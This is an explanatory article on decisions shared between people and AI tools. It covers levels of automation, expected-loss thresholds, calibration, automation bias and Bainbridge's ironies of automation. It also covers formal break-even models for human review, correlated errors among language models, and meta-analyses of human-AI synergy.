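# Deciding under uncertainty while people and AI tools share the decision

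## What it means for people and AI tools to share a decision

A shared decision is one to which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) tool both contribute. For example, a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked up, or a bank clerk decides whether to release a payment that a fraud model has held back. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people and machines divide work since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in cockpits, control towers and chemical plants, and much of the vocabulary for today's tools comes from that research. Unlike an autopilot of that period, AI takes over judgements for which nobody can write down the rule.

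### Four arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, and the driver chooses whether to take it. The driver sees both the advice and the road, so they may notice a mistake in the advice before acting on it.

An AI tool can also filter what the person sees, as a spam filter does. The owner of the inbox decides which messages to answer, but only among those the filter let through. If a job offer lands in the spam folder, the owner never decides whether to answer it, however carefully they read the messages in the inbox.

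Some AI tools act unless a person vetoes them. Autocorrect on a phone, for example, changes a word, and the change stands unless the writer notices and undoes it. The person's control therefore depends on their attention and on how much time they have to object.

With adaptive cruise control, the AI acts within limits that a person set. The driver chooses a top speed and a following distance, and the car then accelerates and brakes by itself. The driver has decided about a class of situations in advance instead of approving each action.

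Researchers have drawn finer scales of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI systems by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each stage of a decision: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A tool might gather all the information automatically and leave the analysis entirely to a person.

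The newest scales concern AI agents, programs that browse, run code or write documents on a user's behalf. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) keep the agent and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and vary only the user's role. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits a joint plan and can take over any step. A consultant comments on and pauses work that the agent plans and runs. The agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only watch. They conclude that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can stop before every action.

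An approver and a veto holder can both stop an agent's action, but the agent waits if the approver is asleep, whereas it goes ahead if the veto holder is asleep.

Labels can also mislead about who does the thinking. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that most recommendation tools finish their analysis before the person begins. The person then works backwards from the output to decide whether it is acceptable. An arrangement described as advice may therefore have made the person a supervisor with a veto. This argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test it with an experiment, but it explains why the formal description of an arrangement is weak evidence about how people use it.

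### A split that keeps moving

Partial integration is the period in which AI does a large part of a decision task while people still hold formal authority or fill the gaps. The period is transitional because the division of work keeps changing. A tool that ranked applications last year may reject some this year. In driving, the division can change within a single trip. De Winter, who works on automated driving, credits Sheridan and Verplank with first asking whether a person and a computer should share control by working on the task together or trade it by handing the whole task back and forth.

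People's skills and rules lag behind these moves. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes (*Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, The Straits Times). This rule relies on senior engineers, most of whom presumably learned to judge code by writing it, but it does not train anyone to replace them.

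No one knows an AI tool's error rate on new cases. A developer can measure its errors on past cases with known answers, but that rate no longer describes the tool's performance once the tool changes or is used with different people or in different situations. The reviewer therefore has to decide how much to trust the tool before there is enough evidence to settle the question.

### Estimate, confidence and threshold

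Deciding under uncertainty requires an estimate of how likely something is, a degree of confidence in that estimate, and a probability threshold for acting. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $50 loss. If the loss has probability p, doing nothing costs $50p on average, so taking the precaution is cheaper whenever p exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

Suppose closing a lane on a bridge costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if a bearing fails. The inspector should then close the lane if the chance of failure is above 2%. If she puts that chance at 3%, the expected loss from leaving the lane open is 1.5, so she should close it. If an AI tool then persuades her that the chance is 1%, the expected loss drops to 0.5 and she should leave the lane open. The change reverses her decision, even though the bearing will probably hold under either estimate. If 3% was right, the reversal costs 0.5 on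 average. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If closing the lane averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%, and she should leave the lane open even at 3%.

Many tools show only whether a case is flagged, not its probability. Someone has set the threshold for flagging inside the tool. A developer who wants the fewest mistakes overall will set it at 50%, which is the right threshold when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. At that threshold, the tool would not flag the inspector's 3% case.

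Confidence matters because "wait" and "I don't know" are also options. The inspector's 3% could mean an even chance of a sound bearing, with a failure risk of 0.1%, or a cracked one, with a risk of 5.9%. A test would tell her which. If she closes the lane at once, she loses 1. If she tests first and closes the lane only if the bearing is cracked, she loses 1 in half of cases and has an expected loss of 0.05 in the other half, for an average of 0.525. The test is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.475, including the risk of a failure while she waits. If the 3% were a firm figure that no test could change, she should close the lane immediately. She can't tell from a bare "3%" on a screen which situation she is in.

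### Calibration, and why averages say little about rare losses

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 70% of the claims a well-calibrated forecaster makes with 70% confidence come true. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower scores are better. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

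Someone who says they are 90% sure but is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, where lower is better. Saying 70% would have scored 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The 0.04 difference is the square of the overconfidence, 0.2². Someone who always says 50% also scores 0.25, so the overconfidence cancels the benefit of being right more often than not. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

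When the event is rare, these scores barely differ between forecasts that lead to different decisions. If bearings like the inspector's fail 3% of the time, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0291 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0295, even though the difference between those forecasts was enough to reverse her decision.

A tool that is right more often can even lead to larger losses. If 10,000 cases include ten disasters, a tool that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. A second tool that raises 209 alarms, nine of them genuine, misses one disaster and is right about 98% of the time. At the costs used above, people who rely on the first tool lose 500, while people who rely on the second lose 259.

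Even the nine catches out of ten are weak evidence, because a sample that small is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of disasters, a tester needs about 300 disasters in a row without a miss. If one case in a thousand is a disaster, that takes about 300,000 cases. No such record exists for losses that happen once in a generation, and results on everyday cases are a poor substitute, since rare cases are often rare because they are unlike everyday ones.

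### Good decisions, bad outcomes, and who answers

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision behind it was good. Closing the lane at a 3% risk of failure was right, but in 97 of 100 such cases the bearing would have held and the closure will look like a waste. After a collapse, an inquiry may call an inspector careless for leaving the lane open, even if her estimate of a 1% risk was well founded. A fair judgment of her decision depends on what she knew, what she could have found out in time, and what threshold the stakes called for.

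Something can also cause a result without being answerable for it. If the tool's 1% figure changed the inspector's mind and the bearing failed, the tool's output was a cause of the failure, in the sense that she would have closed the lane without it. But the tool cannot lose a licence or pay damages, whereas the inspector can, and perhaps so can the agency that bought the tool or the firm that sold it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to be answerable. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which The Straits Times quotes, describes an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

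### Automation bias

Automation bias means following automated advice that contradicts the available evidence, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A Straits Times column mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, students who followed robots away from fire exits in a simulated emergency, and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object on the road. The column doesn't give the conditions of these tests, so the examples show that automation bias happens but are weak evidence of how often.

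A person who takes a tool's bad advice shows automation bias only if they had evidence at hand that should have changed the decision. A bad result alone doesn't prove the bias, because deferring to a tool that is right more often than its user can be sound policy even though it will sometimes go wrong. Likewise, someone who never saw a job offer because a filter sent it to spam has not shown the bias, unless something else gave them reason to look in the spam folder.

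People can also rely on AI tools too little. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of risks in work with AI, describes both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting an otherwise accurate tool after seeing it fail once. The review treats both as miscalibrated trust, in which the person's reliance does not match what the tool can do.

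### The worry before AI: Fitts and Bainbridge

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, written for American aviation planners, the psychologist Paul Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. People, they thought, surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They were right to add that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Software now transcribes speech and reads scans, so pattern perception no longer separates people from machines as clearly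 as it did.

The pages around the famous list bear more directly on shared decisions than the list itself. Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could effectively monitor an automatic system. During long stretches of inactivity, people grow bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. An alarm that wakes them solves only part of the problem, because a controller who takes over needs to know the current traffic picture and how it looked shortly before. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control. It is less clear how firmly they held all this. They called it well supported in one place but elsewhere listed it as a hypothesis to test in power plants and military lookout posts, and the committee chairman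 predicted disagreement in his foreword.

Later critics objected to comparing people and machines item by item. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) collect their arguments, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods's complaint that the list assumes fixed strengths and weaknesses, whereas introducing a computer creates new ones in the people who work with it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated, namely whatever machines do better. They can be right about that without refuting the critics, because a theory of what people automate does not predict how well the remaining person will perform.

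In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the role left to human operators after automation. She began with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to eliminate them. Such a designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

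Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade with disuse. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a novice, at a time when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, and this takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

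People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer makes the decision because human judgement is inadequate to it, the operator has what Bainbridge called an "impossible task", with no good basis for telling an acceptable decision from a bad one.

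She recommended automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap, a period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulator practice where hands-on control is impossible. But she recognized that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. This matters for rare, high-loss decisions because the better the tool, the less practice its reviewer has had when it fails.

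Bainbridge based her argument on studies of attention, process control and flight decks, and it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Regulators have still taken it seriously. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design guidance requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system passively.

She assumed that engineers could fully specify the computer's decisions, so the operator's difficulty was checking quickly enough that the machine was following its rules. This step of her argument changes with AI, because many AI tools have no stated rule to check against. The reviewer may still know something about the case that was missing from the tool's inputs, and whether that makes a human check worth the effort can be formulated as a mathematical problem.

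## Formal models of when a human check improves an AI decision

Suppose an AI tool decides whether insurance claims are genuine, and a person reviews each answer before it takes effect. The tool errs at rate e. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors (the catch rate) and changes a share f of its correct answers (the needless-override rate). Because there are only two possible answers, every change either corrects an error or introduces one.

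### The break-even condition

A final answer can be right for two reasons. Either the tool was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, which happens in (1 − e)(1 − f) of cases, or the tool was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in ec of cases. The accuracy of the pair is therefore

(1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

The tool alone is right in 1 − e of cases. Subtracting that from the accuracy with review leaves ec − (1 − e)f, so review raises accuracy only if the share of answers the reviewer corrects, ec, exceeds the share they spoil, (1 − e)f.

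Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the tool's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the tool errs on 10% of claims, then out of 1,000 claims the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. The pair scores 90.5%, against 90% for the tool alone. If the developer then cuts the tool's error rate to 2%, the same reviewer corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils 49 right ones, which lowers accuracy from 98% for the tool alone to 94.1% for the pair.

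If a reviewer corrects a share c of the tool's errors and spoils a share f of its correct answers, review does more harm than good once the tool's error rate falls below f/(c + f). For a reviewer who catches half the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers, that threshold is about 9%. Catching more errors doesn't help much once the tool is good. At an error rate of 2%, the tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and a reviewer who caught all 20 would still spoil 49 correct answers. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors helps only if they spoil no more than about 1% of the correct answers.

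In practice, c and f probably change as the tool improves. If the developer fixes the obvious errors first, the remaining ones are harder to spot and c falls. A reviewer who learns that the tool has improved may overrule it less often, which would also lower f. The condition still fits the pooled experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, combining the two helped when people alone did better than the AI alone, and hurt when the AI alone did better.

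A pair that passes this test may still lack synergy, because the test compares the pair only with the tool. If the reviewer would get 92% of claims right unaided, the pair, at 90.5%, is less accurate than the reviewer alone.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related limit for parties who each give a well-calibrated probability. A rule for combining their probabilities is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party. Without further assumptions about how the parties' information overlaps, every reliable rule amounts to always following the same party. The theorem still allows for a party who steps in only on obvious cases. Such a reviewer has an f close to zero, so they can meet the break-even condition even when the tool rarely errs.

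### When a missed error costs far more than a false alarm

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a tool clears batches of food for sale, and 2% of the batches it clears are contaminated. Selling a contaminated batch causes a loss of 100, and holding back a sound one causes a loss of 1. Without a review, 1,000 cleared batches include 20 contaminated ones, for a total loss of 2,000. The reviewer from the insurance example would stop 10 of those but also hold back 49 sound batches, for a total loss of 1,049. The review lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.1% but cuts the loss by almost half.

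If a missed error loses L and a needless override loses K, the review is worthwhile when ecL exceeds (1 − e)fK plus the cost of the review itself. Ignoring the cost of the review, if L is 100 times K, this reviewer is worth having until the tool's error rate falls below about 0.1%, instead of 9%. This is the main formal argument for keeping people involved in rare, high-loss decisions.

The argument depends on the reviewer's own mistakes doing little harm. That is true in the food example because the reviewer sees only batches the tool has cleared and can't release one it has held back. A reviewer who can also dismiss alarms can let a disaster happen by dismissing a correct one. The tool described earlier raises 209 alarms in 10,000 cases and catches nine disasters out of ten. Suppose a precaution costs 1, and the reviewer again catches half of each kind of error and spoils 5% of each kind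 of correct answer.

| Arrangement | Disasters missed, on average | Precautions taken | Total loss if a disaster costs 50 | Total loss if a disaster costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 1 | 209 | 259 | 5,209 |
| Reviewer can change any answer | 0.95 | 599 | 646 | 5,349 |
| Reviewer can only add alarms | 0.5 | 699 | 724 | 3,199 |

The reviewer who can change any answer has a 50% chance of catching the one disaster that the tool missed, but also dismisses 5% of the nine genuine alarms, which almost cancels the benefit. This review is worthwhile only if a disaster costs more than about 7,800 times as much as a precaution. For the reviewer who can only add alarms, the threshold is 980 times. So when losses are very large, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer can dismiss alarms as well as add them. Both figures assume that the reviewer catches half of the missed disasters,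 and ten disasters are too few to establish that rate.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the mathematics of what a procedure can compute, to sort human checks by what the person can do. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only halt the machine or let it finish, like a driver who accepts or rejects a single proposed route. In an "endpoint action", the person makes one final choice, such as choosing among several routes. In an "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the work back and forth.

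They aim to prevent harm rather than raise average accuracy, and they argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety because the person can influence more of the process. Their formal model treats the person as a fixed source of answers and has no error rates, so it describes what an arrangement makes possible but can't predict how often it will work. They also point out that common designs ask the reviewer to correct the output, which requires someone as capable as the machine at the task. Someone who can abort the task only has to recognise that something is wrong. Being able to abort helps when stopping is safe, as with a batch of food, but helps much less in an aircraft in flight.

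### Whether the reviewer looks

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer examines each case. Looking takes time and attention, and a self-interested reviewer will look only if

e × c × (the loss the reviewer bears) > the cost of looking

Suppose checking a case takes the reviewer $2 worth of effort, an error costs $1,000, and the reviewer catches half of the errors in the cases they check. If they bear the whole loss, each check is worth $50 to them at an error rate of 10% and $10 at 2%, and they stop checking once the error rate falls below 0.4%. If they bear only 5% of the loss, each check is worth $2.50 to them at an error rate of 10% but only 50 cents at 2%. They stop checking when the error rate is 2%, even though each check would still save $10 on average.

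A reviewer who approves everything without looking has a catch rate and a needless-override rate of zero, so the reviewer and the tool together perform exactly as the tool would alone. The harm comes when others act on the belief that someone is checking. For example, an organisation might use the tool on riskier cases than it would otherwise allow.

The gap is widest for catastrophes, because one person can lose only so much. Suppose the tool has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing a case and causing a $100 million loss. A look that catches half of such errors is worth $50. If the reviewer can lose at most a $100,000 job, the same look is worth 5 cents to them. Many people also check carefully out of conscience or professional pride. The inequality can count those motives as part of the reviewer's loss, but a long run of correct answers weakens them too. An employer can strengthen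 the incentive by planting errors and rewarding reviewers who find them, which also helps to measure c.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies how an employee's effort depends on whether the employee or an AI has the final say. In the model, an employer wants to pick the best of several projects. The employee can work to find out what the projects are worth, and the AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost. The AI picks the employer's favourite project, while the employee would pick their own favourite.

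If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the benefit of working is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the AI finds something. If the employee has the final say, the benefit is proportional to 1 − βE, where β is the value to the employee of the employer's favourite project as a fraction of the value of their own. Since β is at most 1, employees with the final say work at least as hard as those without it, but a better AI makes both work less.

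Suppose E is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The employee then finds the answer with probability 0.4 if the AI has the final say and 0.7 if the employee does. If the employee's favourite project gives the employer 90% of the best possible value, the employer gets 74% of that value on average when the AI decides and 81% when the employee decides. In this example, the employer does better by giving the employee authority, even though their interests differ.

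With the same effort cost and identical interests, the employer gets E + (1 − E)² of the best possible value when the AI decides, where E is the probability that the AI finds the answer. That is 100% without an AI, 75% with an AI that finds the answer half the time, and 100% again with a perfect one. The imperfect AI in this example is worse than none, but the example exaggerates the loss because it assumes that an unaided employee always finds the answer. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. The employer might even choose one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, so that the employee works to avoid them.

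In the basic model, the AI either finds the right answer or finds nothing, so nobody has to catch a confident mistake. A later version includes worse recommendations, but the employee responds by searching harder on their own and never inspects the AI's answer. The model also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is, which is hard to defend for rare disasters. It leaves out pay, penalties and the gradual loss of skill.

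Experiments support the direction of the effect, but its size varies. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's summary of a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. The paper estimates that seeing the AI's assessment reduced the accuracy of judgements people made from their own information by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false.

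### Judges who make the same mistakes

One response to an unreliable reviewer is to add more judges, whether people or AI models. How much they add depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose N judges estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. If the judges were independent, averaging their estimates would divide the variance of the error by N. With correlated errors, it divides the variance by only

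N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

A group of n judges with a correlation of r between them is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/r, which is two in this case.

Correlation matters even more when each checker rarely fails. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of disasters. If their misses are independent, both miss one disaster in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 200, roughly fifty times as many. For two checkers who each miss 10%, the same correlation raises joint misses from 1% to 5.5%. A safety case that multiplies small failure probabilities can therefore be wrong by a large factor.

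Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

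Those agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the r in the formula. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, ten models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The 0.65 figure probably overstates the correlation somewhat, because any mistake in a human rating shows up as a shared deviation in every model.

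More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key wouldn't know which one to believe.

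Having one model check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overestimated the accuracy of those less accurate than itself, because it marked errors they shared with it as correct. Shared errors lower the checker's catch rate in the break-even condition.

A person and a machine tend to make less similar mistakes than two people or two machines do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. They estimated that underlying confidence correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. They combined each pair's answers using a statistical model that accounted for each member's confidence.

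A person and a network also have to be close in ability for the combination to be worthwhile. Let h and m measure how clearly the right label stands out from the noise for the person and the machine. In the model, the square of the pair's combined strength is

(h² + m² − 2rhm)/(1 − r²)

If the correlation r is 0.4 between a person and a network and 0.7 between two networks, adding a person to a network beats adding a second network only if h is at least about 79% of m. If the person's and the network's judgements were uncorrelated, 42% would be enough. The same figures apply to adding a network to a person, so an AI that is somewhat worse than a person can be a better partner than a second person.

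In this study, neither party saw the other's answer, and a formula made the final choice. Steyvers and colleagues therefore measured how much useful information the two have between them, but did not test whether a reviewer could use it. They also counted all mistakes equally and needed images with known labels to fit the formula. The networks they used are now old, but Agarwal and colleagues found even lower correlations, 0.13 to 0.20, between unaided people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The people in that experiment could search the web and the model could not, which may partly explain the difference.

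A reviewer who sees the AI's answer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an inspection report raises the chance of a fault from 50% to 80%, and the AI, using the same report, also gives 80%. A reviewer who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by 4, giving 16 to 1, and conclude that the chance is 94%, although there is no new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper, separates the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion in how the person uses it. If the AI's information largely overlaps with the person's, the advice adds little to offset the distortion.

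### Which cases to give to a person

Agarwal and colleagues work out which cases an organisation should give to a person and which it should leave to the AI. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. The more likely answer is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, and this is the AI's accuracy. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. To maximise accuracy, the organisation should automate the cases where V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy and give people the rest.

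They assume that V depends only on x, not on how the AI words its assessment or which other cases people receive. If so, an organisation can estimate V once and predict the accuracy of arrangements it has never tried. To test this, they had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each with advice from GPT-4o, then tried five arrangements on new participants. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. One small departure was that people, too, found the cases where the AI was confident slightly easier.

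When the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had copied the AI's answer. In the second experiment, people who decided every case with AI advice were right 72.3% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest raised accuracy to 74.9%. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.7%, when the people handling the remaining cases could not see the AI's assessment. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from dividing the cases, rather than from having a person and the AI work on the same one.

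The participants gave the AI's advice too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Professional radiologists seem to make a different mistake. According to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they gave too little weight to the AI's information and ignored its overlap with their own. The abstract makes a similar recommendation, which is to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both, unless someone can correct these mistakes.

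In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues projected what would happen with a better AI. On a sample of the statements, they estimate that people with GPT-4o's advice are right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o alone, at 73.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, scores 86.4% alone with web search, and they project 83.0% for people who decide with its advice. The human check would then lower accuracy, as the break-even condition predicts. The best division of cases would still give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would score 86.7%, only 0.3 points more than the new model alone. The projection relies on how people responded to AI advice in 2024, and people might defer more to a tool they know is better. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer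 key.

The method can handle unequal losses, but the tested division of cases between people and AI treats a missed falsehood and a false accusation as equally bad. If the same rule were applied to disasters, people would not check the cases in which the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. An organisation that set a more cautious threshold would still need the AI's probabilities to be accurate near zero, where the organisation has the fewest failures to check them against. If the AI put a bridge's risk of failure at a hundredth of its true value, an inspector might never check the bridge.

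## Experiments on average accuracy: people, AI, and the two together

The formal models leave open how well people combine an AI's answers with their own. Experimenters can measure this by giving the same task to people alone, an AI alone, and people who see the AI's output. They need all three scores because assisted people can do better than unaided people, which is called augmentation, and still do worse than the AI alone.

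Vaccaro and colleagues looked for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes, each measuring the difference that working together made.

### What the pooled experiments found

A bird quiz and a medical diagnosis have no common unit, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, M₁ and M₂, divided by s, the standard deviation of scores among participants. A correction for small samples, where n is the total number of participants, reduces it slightly:

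g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4n − 9))

Suppose unaided people average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. Help that raises the average to 76.4 has a g of 0.64, ignoring the small-sample correction. Because g depends on how much people's scores vary, a gain of 2 points has a g of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10 and 0.4 if it is 5. Readers therefore need the original study to convert g into a number of avoided errors.

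On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation but no synergy. Part of the shortfall is a statistical artefact, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, but with 50 people in each group this should lower g by less than 0.1.

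The results depended on the task, and the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The g for synergy was −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it was based on only 34 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Adding the AI produced synergy when people were better (g = +0.46), but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks.

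| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its error rate can't explain why adding people lowered accuracy on reviews and raised it on birds. The people identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors to reach 90% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this directly, and the break-even condition predicts that adding people to a very accurate tool will lower accuracy even if their judgement stays the same.

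The averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. Differences between the experiments, rather than sampling error, account for about 98% of the variation in the synergy results. Most of the tools were older classification or prediction systems, not language models. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but it comes from only four effect sizes, so the true figure could easily be zero or negative.

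Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that most of the experiments also counted every error equally, so the pooled figures can't show whether people prevent rare but very serious errors. Preventing those errors might justify including people in the decision.

### The same pattern with language models

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise capable AI systems, reports that the overall loss from working together disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to expect newer AI to do better.

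A larger analysis does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The intervals in the two analyses overlap, so the results don't show that the loss has grown, but there is no sign that it has disappeared.

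Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. The other 88% could show whether AI improved people's accuracy, but not whether people using AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that most of the gain in their fact-checking experiment came from dividing the cases. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

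AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, including choosing the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had another company's model audit random samples. It agreed with 90% of the selection decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers where it checked them. This is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

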